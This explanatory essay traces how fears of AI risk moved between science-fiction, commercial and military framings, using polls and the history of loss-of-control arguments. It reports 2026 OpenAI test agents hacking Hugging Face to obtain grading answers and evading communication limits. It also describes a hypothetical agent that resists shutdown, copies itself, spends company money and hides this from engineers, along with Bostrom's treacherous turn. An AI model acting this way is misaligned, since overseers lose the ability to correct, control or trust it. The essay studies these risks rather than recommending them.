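# How attitudes to AI risk changed: science-fiction fears of rogue superintelligence, and commercial and military concerns

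## What is said to have changed

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do tasks that people do by thinking, such as holding a conversation, planning or writing software. People worried about such machines long before anyone could build them. Some fear that a machine will escape human control, while others fear how companies will use AI for profit, or how states and armies will use it against one another. According to a widely repeated account, these worries arose in sequence and became more realistic over time.

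In this account, people at first knew AI only from novels and films, and feared a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task, that would turn on its makers. Asia Times attributes the Western fear of runaway AI in good part to the science fiction of the 1980s, and Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a critical essay, traces it back to Isaac Asimov's robot stories. When companies began selling AI, attention moved to jobs, profits and the companies' conduct. Finally, governments began to treat AI as a weapon and as something to compete for. Freethink's *How AI is being drafted for a digital cold war* describes how OpenAI and Meta loosened their rules on military use in 2024. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, writes that Washington and the companies have come to treat AI systems as "strategic national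 assets" first and products second.

### Who is supposed to have changed

In this account, "people" covers at least four groups: the public, AI researchers, company leaders and governments. Their views appear in different sources: polls of the public, surveys of researchers, executives' interviews and lobbying, and governments' published strategies and contracts. A philosopher's fear of superintelligence in 2005 and a call-centre worker's fear of dismissal in 2026 are the views of two different people, so they don't show that anyone changed their mind.

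The groups did not all change their views at the same time. According to the common account, governments should have been turning from science-fiction fears to commercial concerns by September 2023, when chatbots were widely sold. But that month O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, warned policymakers against focusing too much on superintelligence.

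Company leaders need separate treatment because they have something to sell. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a system that matches people at most intellectual tasks. He said OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official came to regard this as a sales pitch. In 2025 the US government invited comments on its plans for AI, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents how thoroughly the large companies' replies adopted the language of national security. Such replies are better evidence of what companies expect to persuade a government than of what people at those companies worry about.

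News coverage is also an unreliable guide to public opinion, because some of what looks like a shift in American attitudes was publicity. Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021), in *Contending Frames*, searched US news from 2012 to 2020 and found 125,567 articles that mentioned AI. Only 2.6 percent of these used any of the four frames they were looking for: AI as a race, as killer robots, as an economic gold rush or as the end of work. Race language appeared most often on PR Newswire, a service that distributes companies' press releases, which accounted for 380 of the 1,702 cases, compared with 105 in *The New York Times*.

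### Three frames

In the standard definition, by the communication scholar Robert Entman, to frame an issue is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality" and make them stand out, so as to promote a particular account of the problem, its cause and its remedy (reproduced in Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)*). *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) is based on interviews with 57 AI professionals and an analysis of millions of articles and posts. It uses the sociological idea of a "framing contest", in which professionals, users and journalists promote competing frames while a technology is still unsettled.

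The common account involves three ways of framing AI risk. A single example can show how they differ: an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks by itself) that finds and exploits flaws in other people's software.

| Frame | The problem | The cause | Usual remedies | A sentence about the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | People can no longer correct or stop the system | The system's own behaviour, and developers who do not understand it | Safety research, a pause, a ban | "The agent could escape from its test environment and resist attempts to shut it down." |
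| Commercial | AI costs people jobs, money or privacy | Companies in pursuit of profit | Regulation, lawsuits, labour protection | "The company will sell the agent to firms that want to employ fewer engineers." |
| Military | A hostile power gains an advantage, or weapons kill without human judgement | Rival states and armed forces | Arms spending and export controls, or a treaty | "Whichever country first turns the agent on its enemy's power grid will have the upper hand." |

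All three sentences could be true at once, but the choice among them matters because each suggests different remedies. For this reason, *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) studies narratives of AI risk as constraints on government decisions.

Actual arguments mix the frames. Transformer traces the Biden administration's policy of denying China advanced chips partly to a belief that whichever country reached AGI first would gain irreversible dominance, which is a military argument centred on something close to superintelligence. This mixing also makes the frames hard to count. Imbrie and colleagues' search terms for killer robots included "existential risk" (a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic harm to humanity's future), and their race category covered competition between companies as well as between countries. Their totals therefore do not correspond directly to the three frames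 in the table.

The commercial frame also includes optimistic talk of a gold rush, so more talk about AI as business need not mean more worry about business.

### A short chronology

- **1920:** Karel Čapek publishes *R.U.R.*, a play in which a company's artificial workers, sold as labourers and soldiers, destroy humanity.
- **1984:** In *The Terminator* a military computer network starts a nuclear war against its makers.
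- **2000:** Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founds the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later an early source of warnings about superintelligence.
- **2014:** The philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- **2017:** China's State Council sets the goal of world leadership in AI by 2030.
- **2018:** Google employees protest against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse drone footage.
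- **October 2022:** The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips.
- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases the chatbot ChatGPT.
- **May 2023:** Hundreds of AI experts and other public figures sign a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- **February 2025:** At the Paris AI Action Summit, investment and competition crowd out much of the earlier summits' talk of catastrophe.
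- **May to July 2026:** AI agents under test at OpenAI get out of their isolated environment and hack the company Hugging Face.
- **September 2026:** The researcher Jacob Coxon resigns from the AI company Anthropic with a warning about extinction, and pollsters find most Americans concerned about AI and human survival.

The last two steps of the common account are in the wrong order, or at least overlap. Transformer dates American fear of losing an AI race to 2017, five years before ChatGPT brought the technology to a mass public. The pattern is similar in the American press, where Imbrie and colleagues found that, as a share of articles about AI, killer robots and the race both peaked in 2015 and the gold rush only in 2018.

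*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), a computer-assisted study of news sentences, found that warnings made up a much larger share of AI coverage after ChatGPT's release than before. Ten months after the release, Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) described "doomsayers" arguing about extinction, "reformers" about present injustice and "warriors" about national security, all at the same time.

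The fiction about rogue machines has always had commercial or military themes too. Čapek's robots are merchandise and the network in *The Terminator* is a weapons system, so anyone who learned to fear rogue machines from these works could also have picked up commercial and military concerns.

### How to read a poll about AI risk

Arguments over whether attitudes have changed often fail to distinguish between the content of stories, what people believe, how worried they are, and how high they rank that worry among other concerns. People may enjoy a film about extermination by machines without believing any of it, so the film does not show what they believe. Pollsters measure belief, worry and ranking with different questions.

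Some poll questions measure belief, meaning how likely or how large people think a danger is. YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human life ...* (2026) offers "realistic" and "unrealistic" as answers. A Politico poll of September 2026, reported in The Blaze's *Poll: Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), sorted people by whether they thought the risk was moderate, significant or almost certain to come about. Other questions measure worry. Quinnipiac University's polling institute asked Americans the same month how concerned they were that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". Rankings measure salience, or how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), AI ranked eleventh of 16 issues by the share of registered voters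 who called each one very important to their vote.

Someone who puts the chance of extinction by AI at 3 percent might tell YouGov that the prospect is unrealistic. She might also tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned, because 3 percent is a high risk when everyone's life is at stake, and then vote based on food prices. These responses are consistent, but a journalist who saw only one of them could report that she dismisses the danger, dreads it or does not care.

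Slips of this kind are common even in careful work. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, quotes the Quinnipiac question exactly, adds the somewhat concerned to the very concerned to get 73 percent, and then writes that most Americans "believe there is a risk". People who are concerned about something think it possible, but they may not think it probable. The *Los Angeles Times* headline of Birnbaum (2026), *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*, presents a judgement about the balance of harm and good as a prediction of harm. In the poll, 55 percent had said that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives.

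The answers a poll offers affect its results as much as the question does. Pew lets people say that they are equally concerned and excited about AI, and 37 percent do, which leaves 9 percent on the positive side. In the Quinnipiac poll on harm and good, 34 percent were positive. The difference between the two results could be mistaken for a collapse in enthusiasm. How pollsters find respondents matters too. Roser leaves out polls of volunteers who sign up online, citing one in which 20 percent of young Americans agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, while Pew found 3 percent with a randomly recruited panel.

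Measuring a trend requires asking the same question of the same kind of sample more than once. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports one such trend. The share of respondents more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in June 2026. The 2021 wording was slightly different, though, as Roser points out, and the question does not separate fear of extinction from dislike of chatbots.

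Combining answers to different survey questions can show changes in opinion that never happened. Pew found that the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in 2026. Quinnipiac, which worded its question differently, found a rise from about 56 percent in 2025 to 70 percent in 2026. Each pollster used the same question in both years. Combining their figures into one series would make fear of job losses seem to fall by about eight points in 2025 and then rise sharply.

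National averages can also hide differences between political groups. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern among liberals rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while concern among conservatives hardly changed.

Evidence for the common account must distinguish between how many people fear a danger and how many rank it first. In September 2026, a poll for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) asked about the dangers separately. Most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, even more worried that people would use it to harm others, and most wanted the United States to develop it faster than China. Respondents could hold all these views at once, and many must have. If a poll instead asks for people's single greatest worry, the share naming rogue AI can fall without anyone fearing it less. Showing that one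 fear has replaced another requires asking about the older fear by itself, repeatedly, and finding that fewer people report it. Pew's series starts in 2021 and YouGov's in 2023, so neither covers the period when fiction is supposed to have dominated, for which the common account relies on the films.

### Four views of the change

Those who think attitudes did change, or should have, disagree about why. One view is that people took their fears from fiction when they had no better source, and that experience with real, fallible products has been correcting them. Members of the AI safety field, the researchers and organisations working to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, more often hold that the early warnings were arguments that owed little to films, and that competition between companies and between states is now confirming them. Critics of the industry respond that talk of extinction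 serves the companies, because it advertises the power of their products and draws attention away from the harm they already do. Many in defence and foreign policy see advanced AI mainly as a contest between states, where the greatest danger is that a rival will develop it first.

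## The view that practical experience corrects fears taken from fiction

People who hold this view think that films gave audiences a lopsided idea of the danger, because a film about a machine that hates its makers sells more tickets than one about a machine that gives slightly bad advice. They also think that some of those viewers grew up to build AI or pay for it.

Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi write in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that debates about AI "grow out of 1990s science fiction", above all the work of Vernor Vinge. Vinge described a "Singularity", when machines would pass quickly from human-level to far greater intelligence and then either eliminate people or turn them into gods. Farrell and Shalizi admire the fiction but call it a scandal that the idea still shapes debate.

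Once people could examine real AI systems, the harms they found differed from those in fiction. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams because face-recognition software had wrongly matched him with a shoplifter. In 2024 fraudsters used faked video of an engineering firm's managers to talk an employee in Hong Kong into transferring about $25 million. Translators and copywriters lost work to chatbots. None of these systems had goals of its own, and in each case somebody had chosen to use one. The same is true of weapons, since an officer decides to launch a drone even when its software picks the target. If this is what AI does in practice, people who fear a machine rebellion should worry instead about the people who use the machines.

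### Early dismissals

Some experts made this argument long before ChatGPT. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, said that he did not work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. The next year Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, published "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity" in *MIT Technology Review*. He had asked leading AI researchers when they expected superintelligence. Of the 80 who answered, about two-thirds said in more than 25 years and a quarter said never.

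The title went beyond the survey, because Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come, not how dangerous it would be. People can have good reason to prepare for something 30 years off. Both men also relied on superintelligence being far away. That was reasonable in 2015, when the best programs could label photographs but not hold a conversation, but it is a much weaker argument now that AI agents have broken into a company's computers. Neither man gave up his doubts when chatbots arrived. Ng argued in 2023 that AI would help people survive pandemics and climate change and that its development should speed up, and Etzioni launched an organisation in 2024 to detect political deepfakes.

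In an essay on LessWrong, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman made a stronger argument, which does not become outdated as the technology improves. They distinguished loss of control from people's use of AI for weapons, surveillance or misinformation, and argued that the fear of losing control depends on a few assumptions that its holders have not justified.

### AI as a "normal" technology

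Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have developed the view most fully. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they assume that AI will become far more capable. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything, but over decades and under human direction. Narayanan said in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026) that threats to human existence are a valid worry and that he is glad people study them.

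Narayanan and Kapoor begin by separating stages that are lumped together as "AI progress". Invention produces new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation, or application, turns a method into a product. Diffusion is the spread of that product through an economy, as users change their habits and organisations and laws adapt. GPT-4, an OpenAI model of 2023, reportedly scored in the top tenth on the American bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor count that as progress in methods and say it reveals little about whether the model can practise law, because the exam rewards memorised knowledge, which is what language models are best at. Building a product that drafts filings a judge will accept is a further step, and law firms reorganise around such a product later still.

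Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, as electricity did. Electric motors did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign whole buildings around production lines and change how they hired and trained workers. Tim O’Reilly, in *Is AI a "Normal Technology"?* (2025), adds that the gains came when owners realized that electricity could drive many small machines in different parts of a factory, where steam had required one large central plant.

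AI also improves more slowly when its mistakes can do serious harm. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself, and losing a game hurt nobody. Self-driving cars also improved through trial and error, but that took more than two decades because an error could kill someone. Much of what workers know is also unwritten. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 debate with the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan argued that AI will often have to learn such things by doing real tasks inside real organisations.

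People who think AI is spreading unusually fast point out that 40 percent of American adults took up generative AI within two years, compared with 20 percent who took up the personal computer within three. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a PC cost much more than a chatbot, and that hours of use matter more than the number of people who have tried it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they noted that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on a given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024.

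These figures are good evidence of shallow use, but they predate the AI agents of 2026. Slow uptake in hospitals also does not indicate how soon an AI company will run a new agent on its own machines.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about safety distinguishes capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is the ability to change one's surroundings. The fear is that a system will gain power as it becomes more capable, and that people will then lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability may keep rising indefinitely. By their account, people in the AI safety field doubt that anyone can keep a very capable system from gaining power, and so concentrate on alignment, the effort to make the system act as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead keep the system from gaining power, using methods from computer security and engineering. These include giving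 a program only the access its task requires, monitoring what it does, stopping it automatically when it crosses a set limit, and making its actions reversible.

This plan assumes that people equipped with AI will remain a match for AI alone. They proposed a test of this assumption, predicting that AI would not meaningfully outdo trained teams at forecasting political events, or trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The blogger Scott Alexander objected that there was no reason to expect evolution to have brought human forecasting anywhere near the best possible. In their guide, they answered that human ability depends on tools as much as on brains, so better AI often makes people more capable too.

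Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system acts against its makers' intent with disastrous results, by far the most "speculative" of the risks they discuss. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research may show whether it is, not that the risk is small. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was already on course either to hit or to miss, and further measurements settled which. The risk of nuclear war in the next decade is different, because no measurement today can settle whether one will break out.

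People who hold this view doubt the danger mainly because organisations trust software a little at a time. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them quickly, it would be sent back for repair long before anyone let it run a factory. However, a system that behaved well until it had gained power could pass those early trials. Proponents grant that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem that AI can also help to detect.

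Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that if AI is normal in this sense, bias, job losses, mass surveillance and concentrated power matter far more than a machine takeover, because people and organisations will cause them in pursuit of their own interests. This is close to the change of attention described in the common account, and they give an argument for it. However, they leave military AI out of their analysis because, they say, it involves classified capabilities and needs separate study, so their essay cannot show that people were right to turn their attention to weapons.

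They therefore recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm from any source and recover from it. A model asked for a persuasive email cannot distinguish a fraudster from an advertiser, so they would put the effort into email filters and staff training. They also want early-warning systems, compulsory reports of accidents, protection for whistleblowers, and competition, including models that anyone can download. They oppose "nonproliferation", their word for limits on who may build or obtain powerful AI. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent scholarship, observed that this argument applies to far-reaching safety laws but not to laws on deepfakes or displaced workers.

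They acknowledge that freely available models spread power among many people but would make a superintelligence harder to contain if one ever appeared. A government therefore cannot simply compromise between the two fears, since some measures against one make the other worse.

### What the authors have said since

In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor told readers disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 not to adopt their view for that reason. Their view concerned the effects of AI, so a weak new model did not support it and a breakthrough would not count against it. The view therefore doesn't have to change with each new model, but it is also hard to test. In a footnote, they did say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems improve their own design in repeated rounds. In August 2026 they reported, in an essay listed in *At a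 glance*, that agents could not yet do open-ended AI research, but they based this on two case studies, which is weak evidence in a field that changes from month to month.

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson took up Kapoor and Narayanan's question of whether AI is normal, and agreed with them about jobs but not about danger. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that the two matters rest on separate arguments. Slow diffusion explains why mass unemployment has not happened, but it does not protect against criminals, because an attacker does not have to reorganise a company before doing harm.

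Kapoor and Narayanan's answer to the threat from attackers is that defenders will have the same tools. Programs that find software flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and although anyone could download them, they became core tools of defence. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier transitions did harm, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They do not expect the AI transition to be smooth by default, and they think schools, hospitals and power grids will be at risk. Their preferred policy of resilience depends on public institutions, but they judge the US government's record on it underwhelming.

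The incident at OpenAI happened two months later. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded in September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. By their account, hundreds of agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Other OpenAI agents used an old wiki to communicate with one another despite restrictions, or attacked a software repository. They call these loss-of-control incidents without scare quotes. They place themselves between computer-security specialists and the AI safety field, where most people saw a crisis of alignment, and they also discuss the companies' liability.

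Much of the incident is consistent with their 2025 essay. The agents were looking for exam answers, and OpenAI described their behaviour as a by-product of trying to solve the test. Ordinary precautions of the kind the essay recommends might have stopped them. According to the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026), the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from July 11 to 13, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own side until July 19.

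Other parts of the essay hold up less well. Narayanan and Kapoor located the risks of AI mainly in its deployment, but OpenAI was still testing these agents when they harmed another company. They also cited a program that learned to circle endlessly in a boat-racing game, collecting points without finishing the race, and predicted that agents with this habit would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. The OpenAI agents were also pursuing a score, and they were effective enough to break into a company. Their hacking skill gave them access that nobody had granted. In such a case capability leads quite directly to power, so the essay's central distinction between the two offers less protection than it seemed to in 2025.

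Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has long warned about loss of control, told a conference in November 2026 that such events were already significant and could just as easily occur in financial markets. That September, a United Nations scientific panel had treated loss of control as a practical matter, not science fiction. Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, reject the popular description of the incidents but grant that the systems pose risks. The remaining disagreement is therefore partly about the word "rogue", which implies rebellion, and partly about how serious such failures could become.

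### Who is responsible

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who formerly co-led Google's AI ethics team, and the linguist Emily Bender object to describing machines as autonomous for a different reason. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful systems and raised the question of whether people should build minds that might replace them. Gebru, Bender and two co-authors answered that the harms of AI were already present and came from the people and companies that deploy it. Suppose a welfare agency buys a scoring program, sets the threshold for fraud and ignores complaints. Saying that "the AI cut off a woman's benefits" then leaves out everyone who could correct the decision.

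Critics now make the same complaint about company leaders. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, observes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic warn of a threat to human existence as though they were only witnesses and someone else should prevent it. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, find a similar evasion in the belief that AI has an inner logic that leads it to replace workers. They argue that engineers and investors choose that direction and could instead build tools that assist workers. The education writer Audrey Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, finds even Narayanan's vocabulary too comfortable and rejects the label "normal".

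This is a sound warning about language, and the incidents of 2026 make it more urgent. But it does not show that loss of control is imaginary, because a company can lose control of a system and still be to blame. In *Rylands v Fletcher*, a comparable English case from the 1860s, water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst into a neighbour's mine. The mill owner had not intended the flood and could not stop it once it began, but the judges made him pay because he had brought onto his land something likely to do harm if it escaped.

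### Does it matter that the fear resembles a film?

The origin of an idea does not settle whether it is true. Much popular scepticism about rogue superintelligence therefore fails as an argument, because it only points out that the fear sounds like *The Terminator*. H. G. Wells wrote about invaders from Mars in 1898 and about atomic bombs in 1914. The physicist Leo Szilard read the 1914 novel in 1932 and worked out the principle of a nuclear chain reaction a year later. Only physics and astronomy could show which of Wells's two ideas to take seriously.

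The origin of a belief can still affect how confident its holder should be. If someone fears rogue AI only because of films, and the film-makers chose the plot for excitement, the films give her no reason to think the danger is real. She should judge the risk by whatever other evidence there is. That evidence might support a low estimate or a high one, and her earlier reliance on films does not change which.

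The better version of the argument is that fiction inflates people's estimates of the risk. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found in the 1970s that people judge an event more likely when examples of it come easily to mind. They also found that adding plausible details to a scenario can make it seem more likely, even though each detail makes it less likely. In 1982 they asked professional forecasters about a complete break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Those asked about a break together with a Soviet invasion of Poland gave higher odds than those asked about a break alone, although the combination cannot be more likely than the break by itself. Most people have seen several films about AI, which present detailed chains of events of this kind.

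Plentiful data can correct such errors. An insurer who has just watched a film about a car crash still sets premiums from accident records. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nobody has comparable records for extinction by AI, or a precise model for calculating the odds, and that experts' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. With so little to constrain an estimate, a vivid story could change it greatly. Experiments can test whether films actually affect people's beliefs about AI in this way.

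Even if films do distort people's estimates of the risk, the correction may be modest. If films have led someone to raise her estimate of the chance of extinction from 3 percent to 9, allowing for them brings her back to 3 percent, which is still reason enough to be very concerned. Reassuring stories can distort judgement too. A reader who knows well how slowly electricity spread may expect every later technology to spread the same way. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a forum post of 2026, attributes the popularity of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay mainly to people's wish that it were true. Like the argument about films, this is an argument from a belief's origin, and it is no better.

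Blaming fiction for fears of AI was most plausible when people had nothing else to base them on. In September 2026 Barrett attended a meeting in suburban New Jersey where voters questioned their member of Congress about data centres and about "recursively self-improving" machines that might take over the world. He reports that they had been reading about the OpenAI agents and a former Anthropic employee's warning. This was only one meeting, and the voters may have overestimated the danger, but they were drawing on news reports about real systems.

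## The view that the early warnings were arguments, and that competition is bearing them out

Members of the AI safety field say they had grounds for worry long before any incidents were reported. They trace the fear of losing control to mathematicians who worked on the first computers, and say it rests on a claim about goals that doesn't depend on science fiction. They expect rivalry between companies and between states to be the reason people lose control.

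### Turing, Wiener and Good

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, raised the possibility on BBC radio. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), he supposed that thinking machines could be built. He expected them to outstrip people quickly, because they would not die and could improve their thinking by talking to one another, and he thought they would eventually take control. He expected intellectuals to oppose the work for fear of losing their jobs, but thought they would have plenty to do just keeping up with the machines. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another of Turing's warnings from 1951. Turing said that even if people kept the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled as a species.

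Turing referred his audience to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) for the idea of machines taking control. Its characters have destroyed their machines for fear that the machines would supplant them. Butler had taken the idea from biology. Taylor and Dorin recount that he read Darwin's *Origin of Species* soon after he reached New Zealand in 1859, and in 1863 he sent a Christchurch newspaper a letter titled "Darwin Among the Machines".

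In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) based his argument on an existing program that learned to play checkers. After 10 to 20 hours of practice, it could beat the man who had written it. Wiener inferred that people would not fully understand what learning machines were doing, and that the machines would often act too fast for anyone to intervene. In his example, an owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum output may go bankrupt, with a warehouse full of unsaleable bottles, before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

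Wiener applied the same reasoning to nuclear war. A machine would have to learn to fight one from war games, because learning from real nuclear wars would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the nation. He concluded that people must be sure they have given such a machine the purpose they "really desire". He illustrated this with stories such as the sorcerer's apprentice, in which an enchanted broom keeps fetching water until the boy nearly drowns. Wiener had thus described a commercial danger, a military danger and a loss of control 62 years before ChatGPT.

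Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program, published a rebuttal in the same journal that September. He argued that a machine has no will and that its results follow from what people put into it. This is true, but it does not answer Wiener, because a program without a will can still do something its programmer did not foresee.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the Second World War, added the idea of runaway improvement. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that the result might be utopia or "the extermination of the human race". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he set out the argument that later writers quote. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing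 machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could in turn design even better ones. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction, and he thought science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously.

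Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but whether it does depends on how fast design work gets harder. If each generation of machines is twice as good at design as the last, but each new design is four times as difficult, progress slows down.

Good also considered rivalry between states. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he imagined that America and Russia would build the first two machines, which would meet at a summit conference and decide to merge, and he guessed that this would happen in 1978. He wanted a single machine under the United Nations. He later lost this optimism. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat describes a biographical note that Good wrote for an award in 1998. Good's 1965 paper had opened by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon.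 In the note, he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines.

### Vinge on why a ban would fail

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics and wrote science fiction, made competition central to the argument. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA, he said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that work would continue even if every government were in deadly fear of it. In his view, each advance in automation brings such an advantage, "economic, military, even artistic", that a country that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

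Vinge did not think people could keep such a machine safely locked up. He asked readers to imagine being imprisoned in their own homes by jailers who thought a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free. The alternative was to build rules into the machine, as in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. But Vinge thought rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able, so competitors would prefer a version without them.

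Nine of the 30 sources Vinge lists are works of fiction, two of them his own, and his example of a ban on thinking machines comes from the novel *Dune*. So critics who trace the idea to science fiction are right about Vinge. But his argument about competition does not depend on the novels, and anyone can check it against what companies and governments do.

### Why the argument needs no malice

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the self-taught researcher who had co-founded the Singularity Institute, turned these warnings into an argument about goals. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote with Salamon and colleagues, starts from Good's intelligence explosion. In a chapter for a 2008 book on global catastrophes, Yudkowsky warned readers not to assume that every mind works like their own. He also argued that people can cause disasters without meaning harm, citing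 the first communist revolutionaries, who had expected to make workers' lives better. An AI indifferent to people could still harm them, he wrote, because "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

Suppose an online shop gives an AI agent one goal, to ship as many of the month's 1,000 orders as possible. The agent reads in the staff calendar that engineers will switch it off on the 20th to save money, by which time it will have shipped 650. It ranks its plans by orders shipped. A plan that accepts the shutdown scores 650, and one that first copies the agent to another server scores 1,000, so it makes the copy. Renting more computers on the company's card makes it more likely to finish in time, so it rents them. The engineers would delete the copy if they knew of it, so the agent ranks plans higher if they don't involve telling them. Nobody programmed it to fear death,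 want money or deceive, and it need not feel anything to act this way.

Staying switched on, gathering resources and avoiding interference would also raise the score if the system were counting patients cured or digits of pi calculated instead of orders. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, because systems with very different goals converge on the same means. He pairs it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so greater intelligence does not automatically make a system kinder. His well-known example is a superintelligence that turns the Earth into paperclips because its makers gave it no other goal. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016), responding to Yudkowsky's wording of the orthogonality thesis, agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but was not sure whether he agreed with the rest because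 it contained too much jargon.

The shop's agent does harm only if it can make such plans, has access to servers and money, and ranks plans by a number that leaves out what the engineers want. The designers could deduct points for resisting a shutdown, but if the deduction is worth less than the 350 missing orders, the agent still resists. If they reward the agent generously for being switched off, it has a reason to provoke the engineers into switching it off. Safety researchers have worked on this problem since the mid-2010s and have no solution they would trust with a superintelligence.

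The argument about goals does not require a machine to be conscious or to hate anyone, so pointing out that software has no feelings does not answer it. That objection does work against the familiar film plot, in which a machine wakes up, comes to hate its makers and attacks them. Someone who knew only the films would also watch for anger as the warning sign, but the shop's agent would look hard-working.

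Bostrom gave the argument its fullest early statement in *Superintelligence* (2014). Reviewing the book, Brundage (2015) described its three parts, on how superintelligence might arise, what would happen by default and what people could do about it. Bostrom also explained why a dangerous system might pass its early trials. While weak, the system has reason to behave well, because people would otherwise correct it, but that reason disappears once it is strong enough to resist them. He called this the treacherous turn. Bostrom too used fiction, opening the book with a fable about sparrows who decide to raise an owl before they know how to tame one.

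### From mailing lists to AI companies

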